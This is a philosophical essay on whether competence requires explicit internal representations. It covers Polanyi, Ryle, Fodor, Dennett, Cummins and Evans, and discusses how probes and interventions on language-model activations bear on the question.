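# Competence without explicit representation, and what a neural network's internal states can show about what it knows

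## Stored knowledge, internal states and the ways of reading them

Many English speakers use the word "stride" correctly for years but could not define it. They apply it to a long, purposeful step and not to a shuffle, and they understand a sentence about somebody taking bad news in his stride. But if someone asks them what the word means, they define it poorly or demonstrate it by walking. Such a speaker may have a stored definition that she consults without noticing. Or she may have nothing in her that states the meaning, only an ability to use the word that she gained from years of hearing and speaking English. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued over such cases since the 1960s, and they now also argue about language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. These models use "stride" about as well as people do, and researchers with access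 to a model can record its internal workings number by number, which nobody can do with a human speaker.

The speaker has competence, which is a reliable ability to do something correctly across many cases, such as using a word or adding numbers. The dispute is over whether competence needs representations and, if so, what sort. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as standing for it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they are not representations for the tree because the tree doesn't use them as a record. A representation is explicit when the system can use its content with little or no further computation. If the speaker had a dictionary entry for "stride" in her head and could look it up in a single step, that entry would be an explicit representation of what the word means.

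### Three senses of "tacit"

Writers often call knowledge like hers tacit. They may mean that she cannot put it into words, that she is not conscious of it, or that nothing inside her explicitly encodes it. Switching between these meanings without saying so causes a lot of confusion.

The idea of knowledge that people cannot put into words owes most to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still cycle happily. Polanyi's explanation is that the cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular acts, which he knows only through what they contribute to it. If he turned his full attention to those acts, he would wobble. On this account, words work the same way. A speaker relies on a word to attend to the thing it means, and "table"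 loses its meaning for anyone who says it twenty times while attending to the lips and tongue. Polanyi also used the example of recognising a face. The British police of his day kept a slide file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result still served only as one clue among others.

Polanyi also made the stronger claim that because the cyclist knows how to ride, he must know how to perform each of the acts that make up riding, though he cannot say what they are. This inference is open to doubt, because someone could accept everything Polanyi observed about cyclists and still hold that the trained body coordinates its muscles without the cyclist having any knowledge of the individual acts beyond the skill of riding.

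A person can be conscious of doing something without being able to explain how, and Polanyi was careful to make this distinction. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but cannot say what principles keep him upright. At the other extreme, Polanyi cited an experiment by the psychologist Ralph Hefferline and his collaborators, whose subjects learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying its electrical trace a million times. Like the skier, the subjects could not explain what they were doing, but they were also unaware of doing it.

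Whether a person can report something she knows does not settle how the information is encoded. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, separates explicit attitudes, such as knowledge that a person can report or bring to mind, from explicitly represented contents. Most of what the visual system processes never reaches consciousness, but Steiner thinks that much of it is probably explicitly represented. People can also report knowledge that was not explicitly represented. Someone asked whether a giraffe takes longer strides than a mouse will say yes at once, though she is unlikely to have stored that sentence beforehand.

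So the speaker's failure to define "stride" is weak evidence about what she has stored. She might have a definition that she cannot put into words. Conversely, a language model will define the word on request, but this does not show that it drew on any such definition when it used the word in a story the day before. The debate about competence and representation is about what is encoded, and verbal reports are only indirect evidence of that.

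### How explicit is explicit?

It is natural to think of explicit information as being like a printed word. The word has a definite place on the page, keeps its meaning when moved to another page, has a definite meaning, and is available at a glance to anyone who reads the language. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh identified these four properties and doubted that the first three apply to minds in any simple way. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), he proposed that explicitness depends on how quickly a system can retrieve and use the information, so that information is more explicit the less computation this takes.

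Arithmetic illustrates the proposal. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3,125" pick out the same number, but a reader of the phrase has to work out the number before she can use it. "The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" also picks out 5, but even less explicitly. Explicitness therefore comes in degrees. It also depends on the user, because someone who had memorised the powers of 5 could simply recall the answer. Practice can have the same effect. An experienced taster may immediately pick out a flavour that a beginner would struggle to find in the same mouthful.

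The relativity matters a great deal when researchers look inside machines, because there are then two users, the machine and the researcher. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, distinguishes explicit from tacit knowledge partly by how much interpretive work an outside observer must do to find a rule. This is a reasonable measure, but it differs from Kirsh's. For example, a program may hold a list of facts in a database that its owner has locked. The facts are explicit for the program, as Budding also accepts, but no one else can see them. Conversely, a researcher may easily extract something that the machine never uses.

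Steiner objects to defining explicitness by ease of access, mainly because this fails to distinguish what a system could use from what it is using. Someone who knows the capital of France still knows it while asleep, but isn't using that knowledge. The philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin, who hold views close to Kirsh's, would count knowledge stored in a neural network's connections as explicit if the network can readily access it. Steiner would not, because the same connections store many pieces of knowledge at once and no distinct structure carries any one of them. By his definition, a system explicitly represents something at a given moment only if a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry that content occurs in the system at that moment. The structure may be spread over many units and may share some of them with other structures.

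*Explicitness with psychological ground* takes a position in between, keeping a structural requirement of this kind but treating explicitness as a continuous dimension. Steiner is right that the difference between having information and using it should not disappear, but it seems possible to preserve that difference and still keep Kirsh's measure. We can ask how much computation separates a piece of information from its use, and separately whether the information is stored or currently active, a question that has an unusually clear answer in a neural network.

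### Weights and activations

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "striding" might arrive as two of them. For each token the network looks up a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model, and then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, usually earlier ones, and a second module, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

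h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the running total after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the total after that layer's attention module has made its addition and before the MLP has. After the last layer the network converts the numbers at the final position into a score for every token it could produce next. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a well-trained network gives "Paris" a high score.

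A neural network uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are set by training and determine how the network processes any input. They include the table in which it looks up tokens and all the weights inside the attention modules and MLPs. They stay the same from one input to the next and change only if somebody trains the network further or edits them. The activations, or hidden states, are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, such as the running totals h_ℓ. Each activation belongs to a single layer and position within that input. For example, "He crossed the yard in one stride" and "she took it in her stride" give different activations at the word "stride" because the words before it differ. In a model that attends only to earlier text, nothing after the word can affect the activations there.

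While the network is processing a soup recipe, its activations may contain nothing related to walking. It is still competent with the word "stride", so whatever underlies that competence must lie in the weights. A researcher who records activations is therefore sampling what the network does with the inputs she chose, not reading its stored knowledge directly. If something is missing from her recordings, it might have appeared with other inputs, and if it is present, the network may have computed it from the input text during processing.

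Although all of a network's weights are available to inspect, researchers mostly work with activations, because a single weight takes part in processing a huge variety of inputs and, as Budding notes, individual weights do not generally match up with rules one to one. Researchers have two basic procedures for working with activations, one for reading them and one for changing them.

### Probes and interventions

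A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. Suppose the property is whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The researcher collects a few thousand sentences and labels each one, y = 1 for plural and y = 0 for singular. She runs them through the network without altering its weights, and at a layer and position of her choosing she records the activations as a vector h, a list of d numbers. A linear probe then estimates the probability that the label is 1 as

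p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of d numbers, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. The function σ then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, making the correct labels as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −log p(correct label) over the training sentences. Geometrically, this is a search for a flat boundary through the space of activations with the plurals on one side and the singulars on the other. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that were not used in training. If it does well on them, the property is decodable from those activations by a linear probe. The claim specifies a linear probe because a more complicated one might succeed where a linear one fails. Success with either kind leaves open whether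 the network itself uses the information.

An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see how the output changes. The researcher first runs the network on an input and notes the scores. Then she runs it again on the same input, alters the activations at a chosen layer and position, and lets the remaining layers run on the result. She can set some activations to zero, replace them with those the network computed for a different sentence, or add a vector v at some strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. The vector v could be the direction w that a probe found. She can measure the effect with the logit margin, which is the difference between the scores the model gives to two possible answers. For the plural example, that could be the score for "are" minus the score for "is". If the margin shifts, the alteration caused the shift, because nothing else differed between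 the two runs. A sensible experimenter also tries a random change of the same size, in case the network reacts to any disturbance. Changing the weights works the same way, except that the change stays in place for every later input. Barez and colleagues treat a probe's results as correlational, and look to interventions for evidence about what produces a behaviour.

### The views in dispute

The question about the speaker and her word has three main answers, and Budding sets out versions of all three for language models.

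The explicit-storage view holds that a competent system contains statements of what it knows and retrieves them when needed. Budding's example is a question-answering program that replies "Paris" because it contains the statement "Paris is the capital of France". The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a strong form of this view for minds. He argued that when a thought causes behaviour, the mind must explicitly represent the thought's content, though some of the rules that operate on thoughts may be built into the mind's machinery instead.

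Others hold that there can be competence without any such items. The system behaves as the rule or definition would require, and its behaviour may reflect what the philosopher Robert Cummins called inexplicit information, but no internal item explicitly represents the rule or definition. This claim is rather uninformative if it means only that the behaviour fits the rule. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its answers might fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears and a rule about slitted and round pupils equally well. Testing it on new pictures, such as one of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils, could show which rule fits better, but would still not identify what inside the network produces the answers.

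On the third view, which comes from the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when one internal cause is responsible for its answers in all the cases the rule covers, even though the system does not state the rule. Davies calls this cause a causal common factor. Two systems could therefore give identical answers when only one has tacit knowledge of the rule, because in the other each answer has a separate cause.

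These views divide on five points. The oldest dispute is whether knowing the word "stride" means having an entry for it in a mental lexicon, a supposed internal store with a separate entry for each known word. Skills such as cycling or adding raise a similar problem, since a stored rule or model might guide the performance or might only be an observer's description of it. The third dispute is over what a successful probe reveals about the system as opposed to the probe, and whether a failed one is evidence that the system lacks the information. Intervention is meant to show which internal states affect an answer, but a state can do so without representing what the researcher has in mind. Finally, even a state that passes both decoding and intervention tests may not count as knowledge or belief, depending on what else the system must be able to do with it.

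## Whether competence must rest on stored rules and statements

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the view that a strong chess player finds shrewd moves by applying principles that a weak player doesn't know. He called people who hold this view intellectualists. Suppose the strong player tells the weak one every rule and tactical maxim she can think of, and he learns to recite them all. He might still play stupidly. An intellectualist will answer that he hadn't really taken the maxims in, or that he failed to think of the right one at the right moment. Ryle replied that a stupid player would be unlikely to think of it then, and that even if he did by luck, he might not see that it applied, or how. A further maxim about when to apply the others wouldn't solve the problem, because he could misapply that one too.

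Ryle turned this into a general argument, which he repeated in his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. A person acts intelligently only if she first considers a rule for what she is doing and lets it guide her.
2. Considering a rule is itself something she does, and she can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. If she considers it stupidly, for instance by picking an irrelevant rule, her act will not be intelligent. So she must consider it intelligently.
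4. By premise 1, she must then first consider another rule, about considering rules. By premise 3 she must do that intelligently too, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of preliminaries before acting.
6. So nobody ever acts intelligently.

People obviously act intelligently, so at least one claim in the list is false, and Ryle rejected premise 1. He compared the intellectualist's predicament to a world in which nobody can borrow money because nobody has any.

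His second regress argument concerns what happens after the player has considered her rule. Something must turn the rule into a movement of the hand. Muscles don't respond to the rule's meaning, and contemplation alone doesn't move the body, so this go-between has to do both. If the intellectualist splits it into a part that contemplates and a part that executes, a third part is needed to connect them, and it faces the same problem.

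On Ryle's own account, a person who acts intelligently does one thing in a certain manner, without performing a second, inner act alongside it. A good player follows tactical principles without thinking of them, and Ryle calls these principles "the rails of his thinking". Other people can later extract them from the player's play and write manuals that help beginners. But Ryle still distinguished skill from habit. A circus seal can learn a trick by drill, whereas a recruit who learns to read maps also learns to notice and correct his own mistakes.

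### The Tortoise's notebook

One of Ryle's examples is a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. Ryle took the puzzle from Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). Carroll's Tortoise accepts that (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that (B) the two sides of a particular triangle are equal to the same thing. But he doesn't yet accept that (Z) the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that (C) if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it in a notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then adds that (D) if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, they have written down a thousand and one steps and are still adding more.

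C is true, but writing it in the notebook only gives Achilles and the Tortoise another line to reason from. One of them still has to infer Z from the lines, however many they add. Knowing a rule of inference therefore can't consist only in accepting an extra statement. Ryle concluded that it consists in being able to make the inference.

Carroll's dialogue still leaves room for stored rules. Achilles could write down any rule and reason from it, provided he had some way of getting from written lines to new ones that was not itself only written down. The regress starts only if every rule must be a premise. Fodor, who defended inner representations against Ryle for decades, fully accepted this. He remarked that a computer whose operating principles were only written down inside it would be like a blackboard with the principles written on it, and nothing would happen when someone switched the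 computer on.

### Where the instructions run out

Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, told a ridiculous version of the intellectualist's story and then defended it. In this version, when we want to tie our shoes, a little man in the head fetches a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* from his library. He reads the instruction to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand and pushes a button labelled with it, which sets off wheels, cogs and levers that make the left hand seize the lace. He follows the remaining instructions until he reads the word "end", and then he returns the book.

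The little man seems to need a smaller man to tell him how to read. Fodor avoids this regress with the button, which starts machinery that doesn't consult anything. If grasping a shoelace is too complicated for one button, Fodor suggested adding a shop foreman in charge of grasping, with workers under him who search the visual input for traces of shoelace or flex the fingers of the left hand. Each level has simpler jobs than the one above. Fodor returned to the story in *Psychosemantics* (1987), in a chapter reprinted in Bermúdez's *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006), and limited the bottom level to operations such as storing, copying and deleting symbols.

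This is an objection to premise 3. The premise seems safe because "stupidly" can mean either badly or well but without needing intelligence. A player who considers the wrong maxim does so stupidly in the first sense. But a mechanism that reliably matches the shape of a symbol to the right button is stupid only in the second sense, and it needs no rules for matching. If enough such operations, properly organised, amount to consulting a rule intelligently, the regress stops.

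Fodor's picture also provides the go-between that Ryle thought impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a symbol in the brain would have both a meaning and a physical form, and its effects would come from its form. Modern logicians showed that much good deductive reasoning depends only on the form of sentences, and Alan Turing showed, roughly, that a machine can carry out any process that someone can specify formally. A machine that reacts only to form can therefore derive true sentences from other true sentences, as if it understood them.

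I think the reply succeeds against the regress, but it has a price.

 

The lowest-level operations work without stored instructions, so not all competence rests on stored instructions. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, draws the same conclusion from the example of assembly instructions. Someone who follows them must already know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If every such skill needed its own instructions, the series would never end, so at least some skills must work without any.

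A follower of Ryle can reply that if machinery can seize a lace without instructions, perhaps it can tie the whole knot that way too. The little man also has to find the right book. That is easy for tying a shoe, but in chess or conversation, finding the relevant maxim is most of the skill, as Ryle's stupid player shows. In 1968 Fodor called the little man a temporary stand-in for faculties that no correct psychological theory had yet specified. The story shows that stored instructions could guide an action without a regress, but it is not evidence that they do when people tie their shoes.

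Ryle's more radical complaint was that what makes an act intelligent is a conceptual question that no mechanism could answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* record Fodor's admission in 1975 that if this is right, "I am in trouble", and refer to work by the philosopher Julia Tanney, who argues that Fodor's replies fail. But even if Ryle was right about the concept of intelligence, what goes on inside a good chess player would remain an open empirical question.

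### Knowing how as a kind of knowing that

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reopened the argument by claiming that knowing how to do something is a species of knowing that something is the case. In their example, as *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* summarises it, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". The last condition is there because a person could learn from books that a certain way of moving is a way to ride a bicycle without knowing how to ride in the ordinary sense.

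Stanley and Williamson also deny that doing something always takes know-how. Hannah digests her food, but she doesn't know how to digest it. Knowledge might come into play in the same way, without Hannah having to do anything skilful, so an intellectualist can answer the regress by dropping premise 1. A commuter who knows that her train leaves from platform four can be guided there by that knowledge without stopping to consider it. If intelligent action requires using knowledge but not considering it first, Ryle's series of preliminary acts never begins.

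Ryle does not seem to have had this more modest intellectualist in view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he denied that intelligence requires acts of apprehending truths, and readers should not recast his argument as one about inner states of grasping propositions, because that begs the question against him. He did attack the related claim that the untaught reasoner knows the logicians' formulas "implicitly". He called this a shuffle, because it doesn't explain how someone could acknowledge all the formulas and still reason like a fool.

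The practical mode of presentation is supposed to solve the problem of the fool. If thinking of a way of riding practically just means being ready and able to ride that way, then the proposal only renames the ability Ryle wanted. If it means anything less, the fool could have it too. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes the proposal as highly contested and notes that philosophers on both sides have since offered alternatives.

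Stanley and Williamson's thesis settles little about internal storage. Their dispute with Ryle is about what sort of knowledge Hannah has, and either answer is compatible with almost anything a researcher might find inside her. Even if she does know that this is a way for her to ride, her knowing it might consist in the state of a trained nervous system in which no item states anything about bicycles. And her brain might contain a stored list of motor commands even if Ryle was right that her know-how isn't knowledge of a truth.

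Ryle describes a man who has memorised a table of road distances and can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley. When told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, the man can't begin to work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle thought that such a man has the fact as a museum has an exhibit, and that to know it properly he must also be able to use it, as one uses a tool in a workshop. So storing even a plain fact is not enough for competence with it.

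### Dennett's chess program

The best-known case against Fodor comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's review of Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program had complained to Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from the rest of the computation. Dennett saw no reason to expect beliefs in general to match inner representations any more directly.

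The chess program is a harder case for Fodor than beliefs people have never thought about. Someone may believe, in a loose sense, an obscure consequence of number theory because she would accept the proof if she saw it. That belief has no effect on what she does yet, and Fodor could say that it is only a disposition to form a representation later. But the chess program already follows its principle in game after game. Fodor conceded this, and he declined to reply that the program's habit with the queen results from more detailed rules that it explicitly represents. The program needn't represent those either, because for any machine that executes an explicit algorithm, there could be a hard-wired one that computes the same function without executing one.

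He answered by separating the rules of a mental process from the contents it works on. If having a certain thought is an episode in the process, something must explicitly represent what is thought. His motto for this was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation." The rules that take the system from one thought to the next can be explicit or built in. In his terms, programs "may be" explicitly represented, but data structures "have to be". The queen rule has to be explicit only if the machine consults it as a step in choosing a move, and he assumed that Dennett's machine doesn't. The positions of the pieces, actual and possible, have to be explicit because the machine computes over them.

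The same distinction answers an old objection to Fodor's method. Critics said that because planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, the method would oblige him to conclude that planets represent those laws. Fodor replied that one may conclude that a system represents a rule only if the rule is the content of some state that helps to cause the system's behaviour, never merely because the behaviour accords with the rule.

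Fodor's principle, however, is a conditional claim about what his theory requires. If a machine chooses moves without explicit representations of the board, the theory is false of that machine. The reasons for believing the theory of people are separate. One is that it explains how a physical thing could reason at all, by operating on the forms of symbols. Another is that abilities to think come in clusters. Nobody can infer A from "A and B" but not C from "A and B and C", and a system with one operation that applied to anything in the form of a conjunction would automatically have both abilities. A third reason, suggested by chess, is that a program that looks three moves ahead compares positions that don't exist on any board, so something inside it has to stand in for them.

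These are good reasons for thinking that reasoning and planning involve representations of their subject matter, but weaker reasons for thinking that all competence does, since a person can keep her balance or catch a joke without seeming to compare absent alternatives. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, objected to a different step. He wrote that everyone agrees talk of beliefs is useful in practice, but that this doesn't show there are inner states of the kind Fodor proposes. He still thought the hypothesis worth pursuing, just as it had helped early geneticists to treat genes as simple, discrete items. Biologists later found that this picture fitted the molecular details badly, but they might never have learned this without it.

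### Rules and data in a neural network

Fodor had conventional computers in mind, where program and data are easy to tell apart. In a trained network, the weights come closest to his program, because the network applies them but does not take them as input. The activations come closest to his data structures, because they are what the weights operate on. If a network plays chess in the way Fodor's theory requires, its activations should explicitly represent the position. A bias towards early queen moves could lie in the weights alone, so failing to find a queen rule in the activations would not be evidence against Fodor. A network that played well with no representation of the board would be a serious counterexample.

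The match is imperfect because a network's weights serve as both program and database. A conventional question-answering program holds its statement about Paris as data, whereas a network keeps whatever it retains of that fact between questions in its weights. Fodor's treatment of dormant beliefs helps here, because the weights can dispose the network to produce a representation of the fact when a question calls for it. A rule can also arrive as input, as when a user types "get your queen out early" into a language model's prompt. The activations may then represent the rule just as they represent the rest of the text.

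Activations may also not be explicit in the way that Fodor wanted. In 1988 he and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural network models of the mind face a dilemma. Either the networks contain sentence-like structures, in which case they are only a new way of building the old kind of machine, or they don't, and then they can't explain why the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Several researchers replied that a network can combine the parts of a structured thought into a single pattern of activity by adding and multiplying lists of numbers. The parts no longer occur separately in the pattern, but further operations can recover them. Fodor and his colleague Brian McLaughlin answered that a part can't have the effects of a real part unless it actually occurs whenever the whole does. The philosopher David Chalmers, among others, maintained that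 a network can operate on such patterns in ways that depend on their structure. By Kirsh's measure, the parts could be more explicit in one network than in another.

Dennett raised a broader doubt about the hierarchy of little men, though he had championed it and still saw virtues in it. He credited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter with pointing out that simple parts can combine to do a larger job in very different ways. In one of them, a lot of activity has no particular purpose and makes no sense locally, and the system uses bits of it for modest roles on different occasions. Researchers who expect each part of a trained network to have a job like the shop foreman's may be looking for an organisation that training never produced.

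### Three kinds of inexplicit information

Dennett was rather vague about how the program contained the queen rule. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, first considered a dull explanation, that the running system explicitly forms the goal of deploying its queen even though its code never mentions early queen moves. This could happen if the program had a general rule to form the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, and those circumstances usually arose early, when the queen was still on the board. Someone who read only the code could miss this goal, just as someone who inspected only a network's weights could miss a representation that appears in its activations during a game. Cummins ruled out this explanation by assuming that the system never forms such a goal, even while running, and looked for other ways it could have the information.

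He called information control-implicit when it follows from the point a system has reached in its program. For example, a program for finding faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it gets to the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is all right, although nothing in its memory records this. A chess program's habit of bringing its queen out too early could arise in a similar way. Suppose the program considers the lower-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move for them. Suppose also that its designer, thinking mainly of the later stages of a game, made it score aggressive moves highly. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program finds no acceptable move for the lower-rated pieces and turns to the queen much too soon.

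Domain-implicit information depends on the surroundings as well as the system. Cummins imagined directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. Someone who follows them from the right starting point will reach his door, and in that sense they carry the information about where he lives. But they don't state the location, and nobody could work it out from them without a map or a walk. If the directions use parked cars as landmarks, they may lead somewhere else when the cars move. In the chess version, the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, good opponents exploit them in similar ways, and the queen has to come out to protect the knights. As Cummins says, getting the queen out is the opponents' goal. A researcher could study all of such a program or network and never find the rule, because part of what produces the behaviour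 is outside it.

The last kind of information lies in the instructions that a system executes. Here the program does contain the line "if it is early in the game then deploy the queen". Cummins still denied that the machine believes it should do so, because it executes the line without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when somebody pulls it. If a general-purpose computer has the chess program stored on a disk, the interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, reads the stored line, but the chess player does not. If an engineer builds the program into the hardware, nothing reads it.

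Cummins used household repairs to show that representing a rule is different from executing it. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged, and when the toaster fails, she reasons from this belief that she should check the plug. An expert checks the plug without reasoning about it. Cummins thought that they know different things, rather than the same thing in different forms, because the expert knows what to do and the novice has to figure it out. The novice will be slower and will make different mistakes. If the expert's rule has become purely an instruction that he executes, then on Cummins's view it is no longer knowledge, because he can't reason from it or weigh evidence against it.

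Cummins complained that cognitive science had become fixated on what systems represent and was neglecting the rest. He thought the instructions a system executes also mattered, because a system's knowledge can affect what it does only because it executes instructions, and without them the system would have no representations.

### How much is built in, and what the rule explains

Fodor allows that some rules are built into the machinery, but the regress argument doesn't show how many. It rules out a system in which every rule is a stored statement, but it is compatible both with a system that has one built-in rule and with a system whose rules are all built in. A record of correct answers doesn't show how many there are either, since a hard-wired machine could have given the same answers. But two machines that compute the same function may differ in their speed, in their characteristic errors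 and in how they change. A program that represents the queen rule could use it to predict how a similar program will play, or give it up after reading that early queen moves lose games. A program that only executes the rule can do neither until somebody rewrites it or trains it further. Researchers can test for these differences, and the result may well vary from one skill to another within the same person or network.

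It is less clear what attributing a rule explains when the rule isn't explicitly represented. The designer's remark predicted the rival program's play very well, but it would have fit any of the mechanisms Cummins described equally well. How to stop the early queen moves depends on the mechanism. If the program executes an explicit instruction, the programmer can delete one line. If the moves result from the order in which the program considers pieces, she has to change the order or the scoring. If they result from the way good opponents respond, the program may not bring its queen out early against weak ones, even without any repair. Attributing the rule doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and to that extent Ryle was right to be suspicious of implicit rules. The attribution would explain more if it also implied that a single mechanism caused the early queen moves in every opening,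 as Davies's notion of tacit knowledge requires.

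## Tacit knowledge as a shared internal cause

Grammar raises the same problem as Dennett's chess program. An English speaker who hears "the cats sleeps" notices that something is wrong, though she may be unable to state the rule that subjects and verbs agree in number. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, the most popular account is that speakers know such rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that this knowledge is tacit and guides what people say. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asked what such guidance could be. Two sets of rules may permit exactly the same sentences, so everything a speaker says fits both. If nothing inside her states either set, it is hard to see what would make one of them the set that guides her. Quine left open that one set might guide her, but he wanted anyone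 who claims this to connect it with something observable that she is disposed to do.

Crispin Wright raised a harsher objection against philosophers who write theories of meaning. One recipe seems to cover every English sentence. You put the sentence in quotation marks, add "is true if and only if", and write the sentence again, which gives, for example, "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Wright asked why, if this is enough to state what every sentence means, philosophers should break sentences into words in their theories, and why anyone should think that speakers do so.

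### A language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans answered Wright in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), which Bermúdez reprints. He imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are a hundred sentences. Evans deliberately kept the language finite, because nobody could learn infinitely many sentences one at a time, and so an infinite language would have settled the matter too easily.

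Someone could describe this language with a hundred axioms, one for each sentence:

- Fa is true if and only if John is bald.
- Fb is true if and only if Harry is bald.
- Ga is true if and only if John is happy.

She could also use twenty-one axioms. Ten are about names, such as "a denotes John", and ten are about predicates, such as "an object satisfies F if and only if it is bald". The last is a rule of combination, by which a sentence coupling a name with a predicate is true if and only if the object the name denotes satisfies the predicate. By this rule, Fa is true if and only if the object a denotes satisfies F. That object is John, and an object satisfies F if and only if it is bald, so Fa is true if and only if John is bald. This is one of the hundred axioms on the longer list. The other ninety-nine can be derived in the same way, so the two theories give every sentence the same truth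 condition.

Evans saw that a speaker's ability to understand new sentences does not by itself show that she tacitly knows the shorter theory. The longer theory also has an axiom for Kc, so somebody who tacitly knew that theory would understand Kc even if she had never heard it.

His solution was to treat tacit knowledge of a theory as a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. A sentence-by-sentence speaker has a hundred separate dispositions. A word-by-word speaker has twenty, which she can only exercise in pairs, because what she judges is always the meaning of a whole sentence. Evans therefore had to define them in terms of each other. Slightly simplified, a speaker tacitly knows that a denotes John if and only if she has a disposition such that, for any predicate Φ and any property ψ:

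if she tacitly knows that an object satisfies Φ if and only if it is ψ, and she hears Φa, then she will judge that what she heard is true if and only if John is ψ.

Evans used "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, meaning that a single state of the speaker helps to cause all the judgements the disposition covers. If the term only described a regularity in her judgements, it would apply to both speakers and Quine's question would return. In the word-by-word speaker, one state connected with the name a plays a part in understanding all ten sentences that contain it, and understanding each sentence also involves a state connected with its predicate. In the sentence-by-sentence speaker, understanding Fa and understanding Ga have no such common cause. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) describes the proposal as requiring the form of a good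 theory of meaning to be sensitive to the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that make up these dispositions.

The theory has twenty-one axioms, but Evans described only twenty states, with none for the rule of combination. Those states fit a twenty-axiom theory just as well, one that builds the rule into the axiom for each predicate, as in "a sentence coupling a name with F is true if and only if the object the name denotes is bald". Davies discussed the discrepancy in a 1987 article subtitled *Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?* If every axiom needs a matching cause, a speaker tacitly knows the twenty-one-axiom theory only if one further mechanism does the combining in all hundred sentences.

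### Learning, loss and revision

Evans thought the decisive evidence would be a causal explanation of how the speaker understands sentences, presumably in terms of her brain. We could then look for the common state directly. But he also described evidence we could gather without examining anyone's brain.

Suppose that a speaker understands all twenty-five sentences made from the names a to e and the predicates F to J. She then hears Ff and Gf in circumstances that make their meaning clear. If she has a state for each word, she already has the states for H, I and J, and the two new sentences could be enough to give her one for the name f. So she should now understand Hf, If and Jf, which she has never heard, and no other new sentences. The sentence-by-sentence theory gives no reason to expect this. A defender could add the assumption that learning two sentences brings an understanding of three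 more, but that would not explain why it brings these three and not, say, Li or Mj.

Loss of understanding should follow the same pattern. If a word-by-word speaker loses the state connected with a, whether through forgetting or brain damage, she should stop understanding all ten sentences containing a at once, but still understand Fb and Gb. A sentence-by-sentence speaker could stop understanding Fa and still understand the other nine.

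Another test is to change what a word means. Suppose people start using F to mean "tall" instead of "bald", and the speaker picks this up from Fa alone. If a single state underlies her understanding of all ten F sentences, her understanding of all of them should change at once. The sentence-by-sentence speaker would have to relearn them one by one. She might notice the pattern and work out the rest by conscious reasoning, so the change is better evidence of a single state when it is immediate and she isn't aware of making it.

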